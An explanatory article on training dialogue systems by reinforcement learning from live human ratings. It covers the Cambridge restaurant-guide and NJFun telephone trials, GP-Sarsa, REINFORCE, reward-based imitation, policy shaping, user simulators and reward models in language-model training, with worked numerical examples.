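# Training dialogue systems by reinforcement learning from live human ratings

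## Ratings as reward: how the training works

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person by voice or text. Engineers can write its behaviour by hand, train it to imitate recorded conversations, or use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number afterwards, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher numbers. In reinforcement learning from live human ratings, the number comes from a teacher, or rater, who has just talked with the system or watched it talk. The teacher may be a paid worker, a researcher or an ordinary user. The rating is live because the teacher gives it during a real conversation, or right at its end, for what the system itself did in that conversation. The teacher does not have to write a better reply or know where the conversation went wrong.

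### One phone call

Researchers at the University of Cambridge trained automated telephone guides to the city's restaurants in this way during the 2010s. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) reproduces one short call. A paid tester is told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The tester asks for an expensive place that serves English food, and the system suggests Cote. The tester asks for the phone number, hears it, says thanks and goodbye, and judges the call a success. In the group's 2011 trial, described in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues), callers gave this verdict by pressing 1 for success or 0 for failure.

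In reinforcement learning, the whole call is an *episode*. At every turn, the system holds a *state*, its summary of the conversation so far. After the opening request, for example, the state records that the caller wants expensive English food but hasn't specified an area. An *action* is what the system does next, such as proposing a restaurant, asking which part of town the caller prefers, or reading out a number. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. The system learns to maximize the *reward*, a number derived here from the caller's rating of 1 or 0.

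Speech recognisers mishear, so the Cambridge systems never treat the state as certain. They keep probabilities over what the caller might have meant, a *belief state*. For the same reason no action has a guaranteed payoff, and the system has to work with averages. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, write the quantity that matters as

$$Q(b,a) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r_\tau \,\Big|\, b_t=b,\ a_t=a\right]$$

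Here $b$ is the belief state at turn $t$, $a$ the action, $r_\tau$ the reward at a later turn, $T$ the length of the call and $\pi$ the policy. $Q$ is the *expected total reward*, the average number of points the system would collect from now to the end of the call if it took action $a$ and then followed its policy. Many uses of reinforcement learning give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The Cambridge group barely did this, because calls to a restaurant guide are short. With good estimates of $Q$, the system can simply take the action with the highest value.

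The estimates start as guesses, so the system must sometimes try actions that do not look best in order to learn their value. This is called *exploration*, and it means that real callers sometimes get poor responses. The 2011 system began with a random policy. On 29 May a caller asked whether a certain pub allowed children, and the system replied with the pub's phone number. Later in the same call it tried to confirm a search for a French restaurant. On 4 June, given a similar request, it found a pub that admitted children and had a television, and it gave the address, phone number and postcode when the caller asked. Gašić and colleagues chose these two calls as illustrations, so they prove little by themselves, but they show the kind of change that training aims for. Because the policy changed after every call, this is *online learning*, in which the system's current behaviour determines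 the conversations it learns from next.

### Twenty points, less the number of turns

The Cambridge trials turned the rating into a reward with one line of arithmetic:

$$R = 20 \times \text{success} - N$$

Success is 1 or 0, and $N$ is the number of turns. A typical call took six or seven turns. A seven-turn call earns 20 − 7 = 13 if the caller rates it a success and −7 if the caller rates it a failure.

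The caller supplies only the 1 or the 0. The designers chose the rest of the formula, which makes one success worth twenty turns. If the system is unsure whether it heard the type of food correctly, checking takes one more turn and so loses one point. The extra question is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points, because five per cent of 20 is 1. The formula gives odd results for very long calls. A success that takes 25 turns earns −5, which is less than the −3 for a call that fails after three turns, but this hardly came up because calls rarely ran past 20 turns.

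The caller rates the dialogue once, at the end, and the rating doesn't show which of the seven turns were responsible for it. A caller who presses the wrong key changes the reward by 20 points, as much as twenty extra turns would.

### Other agents, other ratings

The restaurant guide is a *task-oriented* system, meaning that the caller wants something specific and a call succeeds if the caller gets it. Dai, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Dialog Management*, distinguish such systems from chatting systems, which try to keep an interesting conversation going, and from question-answering systems. They describe the usual task-oriented design of the time as a chain of four modules that turn the user's words into a formal meaning, update the state, pick an action and put that action into language. Ratings in the Cambridge trials trained only the module that picks the action, which in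 2011 had eleven basic actions to choose from. Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, describes the newer design, in which a single language model does all four jobs. A rating can then change the wording of a reply as well as the decision behind it, and the range of possible actions becomes enormous.

For an *open-ended* agent, one that chats about anything, it is much less clear what counts as a successful conversation. One solution is to rate each reply. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), people marked every chatbot reply as satisfactory or not, could explain what was wrong with a bad one, and then continued the conversation, even after a bad reply. Rating each reply also suits question answering. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, 2016), a bot answered a series of questions and received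 a numerical reward or a written comment after each answer. The paper calls the bot the student and its partner the teacher.

When callers rate each reply, the system can match each rating to the reply that earned it. But this interrupts a seven-turn call seven times instead of once. The ratings can also fail to reflect whether the call succeeded, since every reply may be sensible even though the caller never gets the address.

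All of these ratings are *explicit*, meaning that a person deliberately gives a score. A system can also infer approval from behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, lists several possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. It also classes heart reactions as "implicit" feedback, although a user who attaches a heart to a reply is plainly rating it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies the idea to personal assistants built on language models, updating the assistant online from what users do next, such as asking the same thing again or correcting it.

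Inferred signals require no effort from the user, but they don't measure the same thing as ratings. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What you reward is what you learn* with a small talking robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the robot learned which of six speaking styles to use: slow, normal or fast speech, each either concise or detailed. The researchers ran the same learning procedure with three rewards. The first counted an encounter as a success if the visitor rated it 6 or 7 out of 7, the second if the conversation reached a proper thank-you or goodbye, and the third if it lasted at least two turns.

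The robot developed different habits under each reward. With visitor ratings, it used normal-speed, detailed speech half the time. With the goodbye reward, fast, detailed speech failed in all eight tries, and the robot almost stopped using it. With the two-turn reward, the same style had the highest success rate, succeeding in 70 of 117 encounters. Eight tries are few, and choosing one style per encounter, with no state to track, is far simpler than steering a whole conversation. Still, the robot, the styles and the procedure were the same throughout, so the choice of signal is the most likely reason for the difference.

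### Three uses of human judgement

In the 2011 Cambridge trials, the caller's live rating was the reward. The system entered it directly into the formula and updated the policy immediately.

In *offline learning*, developers instead store conversations together with people's reactions and train on the fixed collection later. This spares users from the agent's experiments, but the agent cannot try something new and see how people react. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people chatted freely with several dialogue models, and the researchers later computed rewards from implicit signs of satisfaction in the conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applied a similar method to language models, using ordinary users' conversations and the feedback they wrote in passing. The paper predicts "major gains" from moving to an online loop,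 but its experiments used fixed data and did not test this.

The remaining option is a *reward model*, which learns to predict the rating a person would give and then scores the agent in that person's place. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in large language models. In Zhang's account, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, train a reward model on human preferences, and then run reinforcement learning against the reward model. The preferences usually come from hired annotators working from guidelines. For part of the reward, Han and colleagues instead used feedback from users of Meta's chatbot. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so live hearts would have been a very sparse reward. The team therefore trained a model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, which let them score any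 reply. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In a live comparison, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the version that gave them none.

The focus here is training directly on live ratings. Stored ratings and reward models are included because they address the drawbacks of this approach, mainly the number of conversations people have to sit through and score. In practice, researchers combine these approaches. In 2016, for example, Su and colleagues trained a reward model alongside a policy during live calls, and asked the caller for a rating only when the reward model's prediction was uncertain.

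### Simulated users

The older solution to the same problem was to replace people with a *user simulator*, a program that plays the human side of the conversation. According to Gašić and colleagues, systems of their kind needed on the order of 100,000 conversations to train with conventional algorithms, far too many to ask of human callers. The Cambridge simulator chose a goal at random, pursued it through the call and could garble its own requests to imitate recognition errors. Because the simulator set the goal, it could also check whether the system had met it, so training required no human ratings.

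Simulators take work to build, and they only roughly resemble people. Su and colleagues found in 2018 that successful calls with simulated and real callers were similarly short and clear. In failed calls, simulated callers mostly persisted until the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up as soon as they lost patience.

Language models have since made simulators much easier to obtain, and researchers now use these simulators to train agents. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator, freezes it, and then trains an agent through repeated conversations with it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator also rates each of the assistant's replies, so it replaces both the human conversation partner and the human rater.

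In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks that researchers normally run with simulated customers. On an index of resemblance to human users, from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the outset and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall scores exceeding the human ones by 18 per cent of the scale. The human participants were paid to play customers, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more.

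### Whose success?

The tester who called about Cote rated the call a success but had never asked for the address, which the instructions required. That rating measures *subjective success*. The call would fail a check for *objective success*, which compares it with the task set in advance. The result of this check depends on how strict it is. For example, in 2011 the Cambridge group counted a task as partially completed if the system named a suitable venue, and as fully completed only if it also gave every detail the instructions required.

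The objective measure can misjudge the system, so a rating that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. In the Cote call, the system answered everything the caller asked, and the mistake came from the tester's memory. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar complaint about current tests, which compare the final contents of a database with the expected contents. Such a check may reject a valid solution that its designers did not foresee, and it does not distinguish a completed task from a request that the agent rightly refused under company policy.

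Ratings can fail much worse, however. In *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service transcripts without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations that the panel found satisfying, 57.5 per cent had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3 per cent of the whole sample, so the panel's satisfaction was practically useless for predicting success. These raters were reading conversations between an agent and a simulated customer, and had nothing at stake themselves. A caller who needs an address and doesn't get it is better placed to notice. But callers can miss failures too, since someone whose agent politely confirms a refund and never issues it may rate the conversation highly and learn the truth a week later.

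Designers who train a system on real users mostly have to rely on the users' ratings. An objective check requires someone to write down the goal beforehand, as the Cambridge group did for its paid testers. When a member of the public calls to find somewhere to eat, only the caller knows the goal, so the caller's rating of 1 or 0 is the most direct evidence the system will get.

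## How a rating changes what the agent says

A caller rates the conversation 1 or 0 after it ends. The rating is useful only if it changes what the system does on later calls, when other people want different restaurants. Three algorithms show the main ways to do this. GP-Sarsa estimates the value of each action and favours those with high estimates. REINFORCE does not need such estimates and instead adjusts the probability of the actions the agent took. Reward-based imitation discards the badly rated replies and trains the agent to repeat the others.

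### GP-Sarsa: spreading one rating over similar situations

GP-Sarsa learns the expected total reward $Q(b,a)$ for each belief state and action, which is known as the *Q-function*. Its older relative, Sarsa, corrects the estimate after every turn:

$$Q(b,a) \leftarrow Q(b,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(b',a') - Q(b,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the turn, $b'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards, which is 1 if they count in full. Suppose the system's estimates are 8 points for proposing a restaurant and 12 for reading out the phone number one turn later. If the reward for the proposal turn is $-1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the updated target for the proposal is $-1 + 12 = 11$. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate moves from 8 to 8.3.

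A belief state is a long list of probabilities, and the same list rarely comes up twice. *Gaussian Processes for Fast Policy Optimisation of POMDP-based Dialogue Managers* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2010) describes how earlier systems divided the space of belief states into a grid and learned a separate value for each cell. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden, here because the system may have misheard.) Such a system can't apply what it learns in one cell to adjacent cells, which helps explain why conventional training needed 100,000 conversations. *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) puts the upper end of the range at 1,000,000 conversations.

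GP-Sarsa replaces the grid with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. Before the first call, the process gives every Q-value a mean of zero and a wide margin of uncertainty. It also assumes that similar situations have similar values, and the *kernel* is the formula that defines "similar". For the continuous features of the conversation, the 2013 system used

$$k(b,b') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b-b'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

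with $p = 4$ and a width $\ell$ of 5. The closer two states are, the larger $k$ becomes, up to $p^2 = 16$. A second kernel covers the actions, and in the fuller account by Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, it is 1 for the same action and 0 for different ones. A good result for proposing a restaurant therefore raises the value of proposing a restaurant in similar states, and leaves the value of asking about the area alone.

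After a call, the algorithm takes the list of states, actions and rewards and updates the mean and the uncertainty of every Q-value. Gašić and Young treat the points that the system collected from a given turn to the end of the call as the true Q-value plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the system had only one such observation, a total of $R$ points after action $a$ in state $b$, the new estimate for the same action in any state $b'$ would be

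$$Q(b',a) = \frac{k(b',b)}{k(b,b)+\sigma^2}\,R$$

A single keypress changes the system's behaviour even in situations that no caller has yet been in. For example, the last turn of a successful call earns 20 − 1 = 19 points. With the Cambridge setting of $\sigma = 5$, the estimate for that state rises from 0 to 16/41 of 19, or 7.4. The estimate also rises to 4.5 in a state 5 units away and to 1.0 in a state 10 units away. The uncertainty shrinks too, with the standard deviation falling from 4 to 3.1 in the rated state and to 3.7 in a state 5 units away.

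The noise variance $\sigma^2$ determines how much a single result changes the system's estimate. Some noise is unavoidable because the same action in the same state can lead to a good call or a bad one, depending on what the recogniser mishears next. With $\sigma = 1$, the 19 points would raise the estimate to 17.9, and with $\sigma = 10$ only to 2.6. Gašić and Young's rule of thumb is to set $\sigma$ to the square root of half the range of possible rewards. Their rewards ran from −30 to 20, which gives $\sigma = 5$, and this value did better than 1 or 10 in their simulations.

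How well this works depends on the kernel. The 2010 paper includes a toy voice-mail system that has to save or delete a message for a caller it mishears 30 per cent of the time. Gašić and colleagues tried one kernel that gave the same action opposite values in opposite states, so a success for deleting when the caller seemed to want deletion also counted against deleting when the caller seemed to want to save. The system was close to the best possible policy after 400 conversations with this kernel, whereas with a plain polynomial kernel it learned about as slowly as the grid method for the first 300. The researchers did not use the opposite-values kernel in their tourist guide, where a poorly chosen action rarely has the reverse effect.

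Gašić and Young compared GP-Sarsa with a gradient method on a realistic system with simulated callers. GP-Sarsa needed 10,000 conversations to reach about the level that the gradient method reached in 100,000. This tenfold reduction doesn't fully explain how the group had a usable policy after a few hundred live calls in 2011. The rest of the reduction was probably because a usable policy takes less training than a fully trained one, and because the designers had condensed the problem by hand. The 2011 system used only four features of the conversation and chose among eleven actions. When Gašić and Young later ran GP-Sarsa on the whole belief state, it learned at least as fast but ended up with a worse policy than it did with the hand-made summary.

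An exact GP-Sarsa update takes time proportional to the cube of the number of turns in all calls so far. The Cambridge group therefore kept only a representative set of turns, 1,569 of them after 10,000 simulated conversations.

### Trying things out on real callers

The usual way to explore is called *epsilon-greedy*. On most turns the system takes the action with the highest estimate, and on a fixed share of turns it takes one at random. If the share is 10 per cent, a seven-turn call has a 52 per cent chance of containing at least one random action. This only uses computing time in a simulator, but with real callers about half hear something chosen at random, and the system keeps trying actions it already has good reason to think are bad. A designer can write rules that forbid the most unsuitable actions in each state, but learning was supposed to replace that kind of work by hand.

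GP-Sarsa offers a way out because it keeps an uncertainty for every estimate. In 2010 the Cambridge group kept the fixed share of exploratory turns but used them for the action with the most uncertain value instead of a random one, and the system learned faster. The method that Gašić and colleagues used for the live calls of 2011 does away with the fixed share. For each action, the system draws one value at random from that action's distribution, and it takes the action with the highest draw. (Elsewhere in machine learning, this is known as Thompson sampling.)

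Suppose the system estimates the value of proposing a restaurant at 10 points, asking about the area at 8, and saying goodbye at 2. The standard deviation is 1 for the first and last estimates, but 3 for asking about the area, which the system has seldom tried. The system will then ask about the area on about 26 per cent of such turns and practically never say goodbye. If more calls confirm the estimate of 8 and reduce its standard deviation to 1, the share drops to 8 per cent. The system thus explores actions that might turn out to be best, and explores less as its estimates become more certain.

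This reduces the risk to callers but doesn't remove it. At the start, all actions have the same distribution, so picking the highest draw amounts to choosing at random, and the first callers get the same treatment as the pub caller of 29 May. Across 1,000 simulated training runs, the 2011 group found that sampling produced less variable rewards than the 2010 method.

With sampling, the system becomes confident too early in a large space, because the variance of a Gaussian process depends on which situations the system has visited and how often, not on the rewards it received there. To counter this, the 2013 paper multiplies the standard deviation by a factor $\eta$ during training. Gašić and colleagues compared factors of 1, 2 and 3 with epsilon-greedy exploration over 20,000 simulated conversations, on a system with 129 features and 16 actions.

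With a factor of 1, the system learned quickly but settled on a mediocre policy. Larger factors avoided this, though values above 3 brought no further gain. Once exploration was off, the best sampling policy did only slightly better than the epsilon-greedy one, but during training the sampling policies earned much higher rewards. With real callers, sampling would therefore mostly benefit those who call while the system is learning, as it should. The comparison probably understates how much this matters, because simulated callers don't stop calling after a bad call.

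Widening the margins has a drawback. In the example with three options, with a factor of 3, the agent says goodbye on a little over 1 per cent of turns, a reply that sampling had practically ruled out before.

Gaussian-process learning can look poor when it doesn't use uncertainty to guide exploration. *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (2017) attributes the method's relatively poor results in another group's comparison with neural networks to this omission.

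### REINFORCE: shifting the odds directly

*Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2017) describes Gaussian processes as computationally intensive and unsuited to large action spaces. An agent whose actions are whole sentences cannot store a value for every possible sentence. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts the policy directly, and Zhang names it as a typical choice for task-oriented bots that learn from numerical ratings.

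The policy here is a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, that gives each possible reply a probability. The agent draws a reply $a$ from these probabilities, the teacher gives a rating $r$, and the algorithm makes the change

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p(a)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make reply $a$ more likely. The *baseline* $b$ is the agent's prediction of the rating. (This $b$ is not the belief state.) A rating above the baseline makes the reply more likely, and one below makes it less likely.

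Suppose an agent has two candidate replies, A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.60. The baseline and the step size are both 0.5. The network has one score for each reply, $z_A$ and $z_B$, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax, $p(A) = e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B})$. The gradient of $\log p(A)$ is $1 - 0.60 = 0.4$ with respect to $z_A$ and $-0.4$ with respect to $z_B$.

The agent says A and the teacher gives a 1. Score A rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 and score B falls by 0.1, so $p(A)$ goes from 0.60 to about 0.65. If the teacher enters a 0 by mistake instead, the algorithm cannot distinguish it from a deserved 0, so both changes have the opposite sign and $p(A)$ falls from 0.60 to about 0.55.

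The baseline can be an average of recent rewards or a prediction for the particular conversation. Li trained a small regression model to predict the rating from the network's internal representation of the question. If the model predicted 0.9 instead of 0.5, a rating of 1 would barely change the agent and a rating of 0 would change it a lot. Without a baseline, a rating of 0 would have no effect, because the update would multiply the gradient by zero.

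| Baseline | $p(A)$ after a rating of 1 | $p(A)$ after a rating of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| none | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The choice of baseline doesn't change what the agent learns on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on which reply the agent drew. The gradient for score A is 0.4 when the agent says A, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and −0.6 when it says B, which happens 40 per cent of the time. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the baseline's effects cancel out. A good baseline makes the individual steps vary less, which matters when each step takes a person's time.

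REINFORCE needs no separate exploration mechanism, because the agent samples its replies from the policy's probabilities. As the probability of one reply approaches 1, the agent stops trying the others, even if it has learned too little about them.

### Imitating only the good replies

*Reward-based imitation* is simpler still. It trains on the agent's answers that the teacher rated 1, as if they were correct examples, and ignores the rest. For a single rating, this is the same step as REINFORCE without a baseline. In the example, a rating of 1 raises $p(A)$ to 0.69 and a rating of 0 leaves it at 0.60.

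The method does not directly penalize bad replies. A reply that people have rated 0 a hundred times keeps its probability until another reply is rated 1 and displaces it. If the agent has never given a good answer to some kind of question, it has nothing to imitate and does not change. Li found that the method could get stuck giving only a subset of the possible answers, and added random answers so that the agent would try others, though this means users receive more bad answers.

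An advantage of ignoring zeros is that imitation doesn't penalize correct answers that went unrated, whereas REINFORCE with a baseline makes them less likely. In the main simulated task that Li used, the teacher rewarded only half of the correct answers, so a 0 could mean either "wrong" or "not rated". Real users skip ratings far more often than half the time. In Li's simulations, the two methods did about equally well once imitation had the right amount of random exploration, so the advantage of ignoring zeros seems to have roughly offset the loss.

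### One score, seven turns

Each of Li's conversations contained a single answer, so the rating applied to that answer. A call to the restaurant guide has about seven turns but only one final rating, which the algorithm has to divide among them. This is called the *credit assignment* problem.

REINFORCE solves this crudely, by applying the update to every action in the call, with $r$ as the total reward from that turn onwards. In a successful seven-turn call under the Cambridge formula, that total is 13 points counted from the first turn and 19 from the last. If the baseline is 8, every action in the call becomes more likely, including a pointless question that the caller patiently answered. GP-Sarsa also attributes 13 to 19 points to each turn, though it treats them as noisy and pools them with similar turns from other calls. Both methods need many calls to identify the pointless question,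 because its effect shows only in calls that contain it running longer or failing more often.

A more direct remedy is to ask for feedback on single actions while keeping the final reward. The final reward is still necessary because a series of sensible replies can add up to a failed call, as with the caller who never gets the address. Google researchers Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck tested this combination in *Interactive reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue management* (2016). Their restaurant assistant received +1 for a successful conversation and −1 for a failed one, less 0.03 for each turn. A judge could also mark any single action +1 or −1. The judge could be the user, or an observer who could consult the restaurant database but had to guess what the user wanted.

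The researchers compared two ways of using the marks. The obvious one is to treat a mark as extra reward for that turn, in their case +0.5 or −0.5, and let REINFORCE do the rest. The other, *policy shaping*, treats the mark as evidence about whether the action was right. If $\delta$ is the number of positive marks minus the number of negative ones for an action in a state, the probability that the action is the best one is

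$$P_F = \frac{C^{\delta}}{C^{\delta}+(1-C)^{\delta}}$$

where $C$ is the assumed chance that a mark is correct. One positive mark gives 0.95 if $C$ is 0.95, and 0.75 if $C$ is 0.75. One positive and one negative mark cancel to 0.5. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those of its reward-trained policy and draws its next action from the result.

Take the agent that chooses reply A with probability 0.60 and reply B with probability 0.40. After one negative mark for A, with $C$ at 0.95, the weights are 0.60 × 0.05 for A and 0.40 × 0.5 for the unmarked B, so the probability of A drops to 0.13. With $C$ at 0.75, it drops to 0.43. The REINFORCE step lowered it only to 0.55. Policy shaping is fast because it treats the judge's marks as reliable, and the designer has to choose how reliable to assume they are by setting $C$.

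Shah and colleagues first trained the assistant on 50 conversations between a rule-based expert and a simulated user who never asked to confirm a detail, such as whether a restaurant served lunch. They then switched to a simulated user who did ask, and the judge marked each of the assistant's answers to those questions. Training ran for 50 rounds of 2,000 conversations. The researchers tested the assistant after every round and averaged the results of five complete runs.

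With policy shaping and $C$ at 0.95, the assistant quickly learned to answer the new questions. It learned more slowly with $C$ at 0.75, and much more slowly when the marks were used only as extra reward. The fastest version needed 10,000 conversations to match an assistant trained to imitate 5,000 expert conversations, and 46,000 to match one trained on 10,000 expert conversations. Learning from marks therefore took roughly two to five times as many conversations as imitating an expert, but a mark is much easier to get than an expert's answer.

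The experiment's design favoured action-level feedback. The simulated user continued the conversation after a wrong answer, so the success rate was high throughout, and the final reward gave almost no information about how to answer the new questions. A real caller who asks about lunch and hears a phone number might well hang up, and the final rating would then carry some of the same information as the marks. The marks were also always correct, and no people took part at any stage. The experiment supports using marks as evidence about actions instead of adding them to the reward, but only under ideal conditions. It does not show how many marks real callers would be willing to give.

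### The same updates in language models

REINFORCE and imitation have both carried over to large language models, usually with a reward model between the person and the update. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, use a variant of REINFORCE. Their raters choose between two replies to the same prompt instead of scoring one. A reward model learns from these choices to predict the probability that a rater would prefer reply $Y$ to reply $Y'$, and the main part of the language model's update is

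$$\left(P(Y \text{ preferred to } Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y)$$

The 0.5 subtracted from the predicted probability is the baseline. If the predicted probability is 0.8, the signal is +0.3 and $Y$ becomes more likely. For the losing reply, the probability is 0.2 and the signal is −0.3. The small positive number $\epsilon$, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge", slightly raises the signal in every update. Without it, online training went well for a while and then collapsed, unless the researchers slowed the learning down. Another term in the update keeps the model close to a running average of its own recent versions.

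The model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, learned in batches of 64 prompts. It generated sixteen replies to each prompt, and the rater compared two of them. The reward model then scored all sixteen, and the language model also learned from the best and the worst, which in most cases no rater had seen. The language model then repeated the process on 64 new prompts without human judgements. The reward model thus extends human judgements to replies that nobody judged, as the kernel did for belief states. When Asghari and colleagues left out the reward model and updated the language model directly from the rater's choices, the results were somewhat better than offline training but not competitive with the full method.

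Their best version also revives the Cambridge group's use of uncertainty. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), online training of language models usually relies on *passive* exploration, which uses the model's own randomness and may never reach the best reply if the model gives it a very small probability. Asghari and colleagues gave their reward model several output heads, measured its uncertainty by how much the heads disagreed, and used that to choose which replies to show the rater. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched offline training on 200,000. However, the choices were simulated by a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Live raters can get tired or change their standards, so they might not deliver the full tenfold saving.

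Meta's training on heart reactions still uses imitation. For each prompt, Han and colleagues had the model write four replies and trained it on the one with the highest reward-model score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Meta's model therefore always has a reply to copy, even when all four are poor, whereas Li's agent had nothing to learn from when all its answers were wrong.

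## What live ratings add when labelled dialogues are scarce

The most direct way to train a dialogue system is on *labelled dialogues*, conversations in which every turn is marked with the reply or action the system should have produced. For most of the field's history, developers had few of these. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes earlier systems that combined hand-coded rules with learning from a handful of labels, which made them expensive and hard to extend to new subjects.

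Live ratings could help when labelled dialogues are scarce. Someone who calls a restaurant information system can tell whether the call worked even if they could not write the system's next reply, and pressing a key is quicker than writing one. Ratings also assess the system's own behaviour, including mistakes that never occur in recordings of competent speakers. Because the system learns from real callers, nobody has to build a simulator. It can also adapt to its users' requests and habits where the training data did not cover them.

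Su, Gašić and colleagues point out in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) that imitation also doesn't account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and that the person being copied may not be acting optimally, especially on a noisy line. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes much the same argument about current models, and says that learning during deployment needs neither annotations nor simulated environments. The trials support some parts of this argument much better than others.

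### 311 calls about New Jersey

NJFun was a telephone guide to museums, wineries, parks and other attractions in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a town and a time of day from the caller. The designers did not know how best to ask for these, or when the system should check that it had recognized an answer correctly. It could open with "How may I help you?" or tell the caller to name an activity. If the caller's answer was recognized as "Lambertville", it could ask for confirmation or move on. Two reasonable options in each of 42 situations gave $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

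For *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues had 54 AT&T employees call NJFun with up to six set tasks each, such as finding a morning wine tasting near Lambertville. In each of the 42 situations, the system picked one of the two options at random. Both options always made sense, so exploration never produced the absurd replies that the first Cambridge callers heard.

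The 311 completed calls showed how often each option led to each following situation, and how the calls ended. The researchers turned these counts into values with

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the share of cases in which option $a$ led from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward. They repeated the calculation until the values settled, then set the system to use the better option in each situation. Under the resulting policy, the system opened with the broad question, asked narrower ones if it had to try again, and mostly confirmed details when the speech recogniser's confidence was low.

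In 124 calls from 21 new callers, the completion rate was 64 per cent, compared with 52 per cent during training. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). Scores on a measure that gave partial credit improved significantly.

However, the researchers computed the reward from the system's logs, not from callers' ratings. It was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. Callers also rated each call as good, so-so or bad, but their opinions did not improve. The average rating went from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and willingness to use the system regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Neither change was significant. NJFun is therefore good evidence that a few hundred real calls can improve a tightly restricted system without a simulator or labelled dialogues, but it provides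 little evidence about how well ratings would have worked as the reward.

The trial also shows how a small sample can mislead. From the training calls, the researchers' model predicted that the new policy would earn an average reward of 0.534, equivalent to a completion rate of 77 per cent. With new callers, the policy averaged 0.274, or 64 per cent. Some shortfall was likely, because choosing the policy that looks best out of trillions, using only 311 calls, favours choices that did well by luck. The model predicted 0.32 for a conventional policy that always asked open questions and always confirmed the answers. That policy might have done just as well with real callers, but Singh and colleagues never tested it with them.

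The policy also adapted somewhat to its users. Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent on callers' third to sixth tasks but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on their first two, although the fall could be chance. Most of the training calls came from people who had already used the system at least twice, so the policy probably learned to suit practised callers. The operator of a tourist line that mostly serves first-time callers would have to train the policy on them instead.

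### Training without a simulated caller

Gašić and colleagues made the most direct comparison between real and simulated callers in their 2013 trial. They recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks involving about 150 Cambridge restaurants. Some tasks were deliberately awkward. A caller might have to ask for a Vietnamese restaurant that didn't exist and then accept a Chinese one, or turn down the first suggestion and ask for another.

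The policy started from scratch. The researchers trained it only on calls in which the caller's verdict agreed with a check against the task, which left 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls. Within those 1,081 calls, it came to perform as well as a policy trained on 10,000 simulated conversations. The researchers then stopped the learning and compared a version trained on 1,000 real calls with two policies trained in the simulator, testing all three under the same conditions.

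| Training | Test calls | Rated successful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real calls | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

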